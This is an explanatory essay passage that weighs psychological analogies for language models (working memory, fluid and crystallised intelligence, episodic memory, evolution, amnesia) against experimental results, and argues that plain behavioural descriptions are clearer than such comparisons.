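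The comparisons imply predictions about how models behave. Researchers have tested several of these on models, and a few on people as well.

### Working memory and long-term memory

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, October 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared a model's key-value cache to working memory and called the knowledge in its weights "a hazy recollection of what you read a year ago". On this view, a model should answer questions about a book only roughly from its weights alone, but much better with the relevant chapter in its prompt.

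Experiments mostly support this, including O'Neill and colleagues' test with invented facts. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) adds that models tend to rely on text in the prompt over what they remember, although stored knowledge of a famous book can interfere.

Patel quantified the contrast. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per training token. Its cache grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of context, which is 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a token carries at most about 17 bits and the cache can't contain more information about the text than the text does. A fairer ratio is 17 to 0.07, or about 240.

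*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes working memory in psychology as a limited-capacity mechanism that selects, maintains and transforms information for the task at hand. By that standard, according to the survey, an ordinary context window is mainly a "passive, read-only buffer".

People discard outdated information from working memory. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether models can do this. Their prompts gave 46 quantities between 3 and 400 values each, in mixed order, and asked for the latest value of each. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 120, then 128, then 125, the correct answer is 125. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 updates to 8 reduced accuracy about as much as going from 200 to 400. Most wrong answers were old values. In earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite,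 people's accuracy also fell, but it leveled off after a point.

Larger models were less affected by the interference, but models with longer context windows were not, and telling a model to ignore the earlier values hardly helped. Wang and Sun's results show that a model can pick the wrong value even when the full text is in its context window, whereas *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the window as having "perfect recall" of a 300-page book.

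People can also keep something in mind without saying it. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate runs, they then asked whether it was each number from 1 to 10, 200 times per number. If a model had settled on a number, the ten rates of "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost zero when it was 1 to 30.

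Huang and colleagues see this as a difference in architecture. But a transformer could keep a secret number in its cache, where the activations from "I've thought of a number" remain available to later tokens. Models may fail to do this because training seldom rewards it. Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties, and it avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of the games. When the prompt named the object at every question and listed the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%, so most of the failures had a cause other than the lack of a hidden choice.

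The context window also holds much more than human working memory, which is usually limited to a few items. If this difference explained why models behave unlike people, a smaller window should make them behave more like people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested this by letting models see only the last 12 to 120 of 188 trials. The models did worse at reaching their goals but did not choose them in a more human way. The paper acknowledges that cutting off old text only crudely imitates human memory limits.

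*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the context window to a computer's main memory instead. The advertised window can be much larger than the amount of text a model uses well, so the paper recommends moving text in and out as needed, as an operating system does. An advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't suggest the window itself selects what to keep, since main memory doesn't do that either.

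### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallised intelligence (acquired skills and knowledge) from fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about something new). In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) connect this distinction to in-weights and in-context learning. They tested 530 people in experiments based on earlier work with transformers.

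Each participant saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a picture in the centre, and had to choose a digit. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the right digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Each picture kept the same digit throughout, so participants could succeed by discovering the rule or by memorising the pairs. Nobody told them the rule, but they saw the right answer after every trial.

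The groups differed in how often pictures recurred. In the uniform group, the central picture was different in each of the 150 training trials, while in the most skewed group the same picture was in the centre 139 times. The groups then took two tests without feedback. The in-context test used new pictures, so only the rule could give the answer. The in-weights test used pictures from training but left them out of the ring, so only memory could help. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

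| Training | In-context test | In-weights test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Highly skewed | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Both groups did well by the end of training, so training scores alone would not have shown the difference between them. Small transformers trained on the same kinds of data split in the same way, and they switched at about the same degree of skew as people did. Feed-forward and recurrent networks learned the training task but not the rule. A repeat with 120 new participants confirmed the human results.

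The memory scores are less impressive than they look because the in-weights test drew its pictures from the same distribution as training. About nine in ten questions for the highly skewed group therefore concerned a single picture. The uniform group had seen each picture only once in the centre, so it had little chance to memorise any of them.

Few learners acquired both strategies from these data, and only 5 of 127 people did well on both tests. When Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then trained new learners on an equal mixture of varied and repeated pictures, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers learned both strategies.

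The order of the mixture affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures first did better on the in-context test than people who saw the repeated ones first, and just as well on the in-weights test. Transformers did not benefit from either order. They learned one strategy in the first half of training and lost it in the second, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The difference may come partly from earlier experience. The participants were adults who had been learning rules all their lives, while the transformers started from random weights, so a pretrained model would have been a closer match.

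In another experiment, participants had to move a small clear window over a blurred screen, so its position showed where they were looking. Those who had learned the rule usually found the matching picture first and then moved to its digit. An induction head works in a similar way, except that the transformer linked every picture in the ring with its digit at once, while people linked only the pair they needed. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

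When researchers apply the term "in-weights learning" to people, they are also only describing behaviour, because nobody in these experiments measured changes in the brain. The rule itself lasted from training to the test. Gradient training had stored it in the transformers' weights, and the context supplied only the pictures and digits to apply it to. So a model's fluid intelligence depends on its weights as much as its crystallised intelligence does.

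Karpathy nevertheless hopes to separate them. In the same interview, he said that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and general methods of solving problems, and that too much knowledge may hold it back. He suggested removing some of the knowledge to leave a "cognitive core". If he is right, a model with less stored knowledge should cope better with unfamiliar material. In Gao and Gao's results with the Qwen3 family, the influence of word meanings and of the examples in the prompt both grew with model size. This doesn't support Karpathy's idea, but it doesn't refute it either, because larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than stored knowledge.

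### Rule-based and procedural learning

Many psychologists believe that people have two systems for learning categories, one that quickly finds explicit rules and one that slowly builds habits from many examples. Part of the evidence is that people learn better from blocked examples, with all of one category before the other, when a simple rule defines the categories, but better from shuffled examples when no simple rule does.

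Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, asked whether one network with two kinds of learning could produce the same pattern. Each item had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, and each feature had eight possible values. In the rule-like condition, one feature decided the category, so short lines might be A and long lines B. In the rotated condition, the category depended on both features, with a diagonal boundary between A and B. Each condition had a blocked and a shuffled version.

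| Learner | Simple rule | Diagonal boundary |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | Better when blocked | Better when shuffled |
| Transformer with gradient training only | Better when shuffled | Better when shuffled |
| Transformer with both kinds of learning | Better when blocked | Better when shuffled |

A transformer that learned only through its weights did worse with blocked examples because training on the second category overwrote what it had learned about the first. Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer on 12,000 different category tasks, so that it learned to learn from context. With its weights frozen, it could solve new rule-like tasks from 32 examples, and it did better when the examples were blocked. In-context learning largely failed on the diagonal tasks. When the researchers let the weights change, these errors led to large updates, and the model again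 did better with shuffled examples.

However, all 12,000 training tasks had blocked examples and a simple rule, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this choice produced the blocking advantage. The experiment shows that the two effects can exist in one network, but it doesn't explain why people have them.

Language models provide some independent evidence. Russin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a task in which an animal's colour set its horizontal position on a grid and its species set its vertical position. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, both models could place most of the others, although nobody had trained them on such tasks. Both did better when the examples were blocked, with related ones grouped together. In an earlier study, 47 of 58 people generalised after blocked examples and 36 of 60 after shuffled ones. Russin and colleagues suspect that language models also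 do better with blocked examples because ordinary writing tends to put related things together.

The two kinds of learning also affect each other. When in-context learning succeeds, gradient training changes the weights little. If the context already makes the right answer 99% probable, the cross-entropy gradient on that answer's score is only 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. If the probability is 10%, the gradient is −0.9, or 90 times as large. Russin and colleagues demonstrated this effect by randomly hiding examples from a network's attention. The network learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it remembered more when they later tested it without context.

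People show a similar trade-off between flexibility and retention. When they have to hold more in working memory, they need more repetitions to learn a response but remember it better afterwards. The same trade-off may explain the contextual shadowing that Park and Zhang found in language models.

*Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people, too, may acquire their ability to recombine familiar parts by learning to learn. If so, children should master slow, example-based learning before they become good at rules. In some studies, as predicted, children have trouble with rule-based categories but can match adults on categories based on overall resemblance.

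But the pairing of in-context learning with rules and learning in the weights with habits does not always hold. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues' small transformers showed the reverse pattern until different training made their in-context learning rule-based, so the match with the two human systems depends on what a network has trained on. The match also fails for language models in ordinary use, because their weights are fixed. Russin and colleagues' network could change its weights when its context was not enough.

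### Episodic memory and slow learning in the cortex

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, from the 1990s, the brain's hippocampus quickly stores single experiences, while the cortex learns slowly from many of them. The hippocampus can later replay an experience mixed in with others, so the cortex can learn it without overwriting older knowledge.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) propose a second benefit in *Latent learning*. A stored episode keeps details that didn't matter at the time but may answer a later question. The term "latent learning" comes from rat maze experiments such as Tolman and Honzik's.

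One test used 4,096 invented codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into others. Suppose codebook 17 turns A into Q and B into Z. The training data contained the codebook's full definition and examples of messages in its code, but no message that used B. After training, a transformer could recite the whole definition, but it almost never encoded B correctly unless the definition was in its context.

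When the researchers placed the relevant training document in the context with some irrelevant ones, the model did very well. Irrelevant documents alone barely helped. Retrieval also worked with reversed facts, and it improved navigation to maze objects that had never been goals in training, though performance was still far from perfect. But the model first had to learn how to use retrieved documents. When the training data contained no documents where learning from context helped, retrieval raised accuracy only to about 6% on the codebooks and 12% on reversals.

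Here the lasting store of documents corresponds to episodic memory, and the context is where the model uses an episode after retrieving it, which is a different role from that of the hippocampus. The experiment doesn't test the hardest job of the hippocampus, finding the right memory, because the researchers always knew which document to supply. A company's chatbot with 10 million stored conversations would have to find the right one by itself. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that human recall sometimes fails too.

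The brain also separates its kinds of learning less sharply than a language model does, and it has no equivalent of the moment when a context ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that connections between neurons can change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime, and that episodic memory can come into play within a minute.

### Evolution and a lifetime

Brown and colleagues' two loops suggest a comparison on a longer timescale, in which pretraining is like evolution and in-context learning is like the learning an animal does during its life. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system built-in abilities before it starts to learn from rewards.

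If the comparison holds, pretraining's need for so much data is not surprising. A person who heard 20,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 146 million words, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. But evolution also prepared that person's brain, so it would be fairer to compare human learning with in-context learning, which often takes only a few examples.

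Patel objected that evolution provides a way of learning rather than knowledge. A human genome has about three billion letters, which take up 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. That is about a thousandth the size of the largest K2-Horizon model and far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Pretraining, by contrast, sets every weight directly and stores facts in them. Karpathy largely accepted the point, but answered that pretraining also builds the circuits for in-context learning, and that this part resembles evolution.

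Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, in a 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A language model starts from random weights, whereas a brain has much of its structure at birth, so pretraining has to provide some of what humans get from both evolution and childhood learning. Placing each kind of learning between two human processes is more accurate than matching it to one, but it predicts less, because almost any result about data efficiency would fit somewhere between the two.

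The evolutionary comparison also conflicts with the one from memory research. It treats weights as a genome, which is fixed from birth, while the memory comparison treats them as the connections in a person's brain, which change throughout life. The 15-year-old in Byrnes's argument spends twenty years becoming an expert. The evolutionary comparison counts those years as in-context learning, but they change the student's brain, whereas reading a prompt does not change a model's weights. Anyone who expects a frozen model to learn as much from context as a person learns in a lifetime has switched from one comparison to the other.

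### Amnesia

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a deployed model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. It attributes the comparison to Google's work on models that update at several speeds. Such a person can follow a conversation but then forgets it, and may rely on a diary, much as a deployed model relies on written notes.

This comparison correctly predicts that notes will help, and that their quality will limit how much they help. It also fits Karpathy's remark that people seem to move the day's experience into lasting memory during sleep, while language models have no equivalent process. Context distillation and Google's sleep framework are attempts to build an equivalent.

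People with anterograde amnesia can often still acquire a skill, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, and they improve from day to day without remembering the practice. A model with frozen weights doesn't improve between conversations unless someone supplies notes or examples. But it can recover a past conversation faster and more completely than a patient can from a diary, because software can put an exact copy back into the context and the model will process it in seconds. The word "amnesia" also suggests damage to something that once worked, though developers keep the weights fixed on purpose, partly because it makes a model cheaper to run and easier to test.

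### Telling recall, reasoning, habit and skill apart

The comparison people choose affects what they call a model's behaviour, and the name affects what they do about it. If a model solves a mathematics problem by recall, its success is weak evidence that it can solve new problems. If it repeats a habit from training, a better prompt may not be enough to stop it.

Karpathy, for example, wrote his own routine for combining gradients from eight processors. He said AI coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard one, even though his code was in their context. "Habit" is a reasonable name for this because the assistants repeated a familiar response despite evidence that it didn't fit.

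Researchers can tell such cases apart by changing what is in the context and what is familiar from training:

| Name | What it implies | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The answer was stored in the weights | Remove everything relevant from the context and see if the answer survives |
| Reasoning | The model works the answer out | Supply the rule or evidence and use new items that training can't have covered |
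| Habit | A stored response overrides the context | Make the context contradict what the model learned in training |
| Skill acquisition | Practice leads to lasting improvement | Let the model practise, clear the context, and then give it new cases |

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield used the first three of these tests. In the test with contradictory information, called the arbitrage test, a familiar picture appeared in the ring, but the rule now led to a different digit from the one in training. People from the uniform group mostly followed the ring, while the old digit was more common among people whose training had been more skewed. Bryan Chan and colleagues gave a language model a similar test with their prompt about the invented city of Kjheergg.

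No single test is enough. The test for recall would have missed what Singh and colleagues' two-layer network had stored, because the network could use it only with the right label in its context, but testing with contradictory labels revealed it. The codebook experiment shows that a model that passes the test for recall may still be unable to use what it recalls.

Success on new items doesn't prove that a model is reasoning either. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. A model can get the right answer from a superficial cue, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend careful controls and, where possible, experiments on the model's internal mechanisms. Gao and Gao's experiments with activations are an example, and they provide stronger evidence than a correct answer does.

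The skill test is the one that in-context learning fails, however well the model did before its context was cleared. A support chatbot that improves in context over a long conversation will not serve the next customer any better. If a chatbot passes the test, either its weights have changed or the improvement was stored elsewhere, such as in a file of notes. Its operators need to find out which, because they can read and delete a file of notes, while a change to the weights calls for new safety tests.

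### The case for dropping the analogies

These comparisons can't all be right, because the context alone is compared to working memory, fluid intelligence, a rule-based system and a lifetime of learning, which psychologists do not regard as the same thing. Writers can therefore choose whichever comparison suits their conclusion. For example, comparing pretraining to evolution makes the enormous resources it requires seem natural, while describing fixed weights as "amnesia" makes them seem like an illness to be cured.

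The names also carry untested assumptions. A manager who hears that a model has a million tokens of working memory may expect it to keep track of a changing set of figures, which Wang and Sun's models did badly. Karpathy himself said he is very careful about comparing models to animals, because imitating documents from the internet is so unlike evolution. He prefers to call models "ghosts or spirits".

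These comparisons have led to good experiments. Wang and Sun took their test from research on human memory, and Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from research on rats in mazes. Both tests revealed weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks had missed. But a comparison can suggest an experiment without explaining its result, and the results are clear without psychological terms. An engineer who reads that a model "labels new pictures correctly while the examples are in its context, and fails once they are gone" knows what to expect from it. Calling this working memory, fluid intelligence or amnesia would only add a guess about how the model behaves in cases the engineer hasn't tested.
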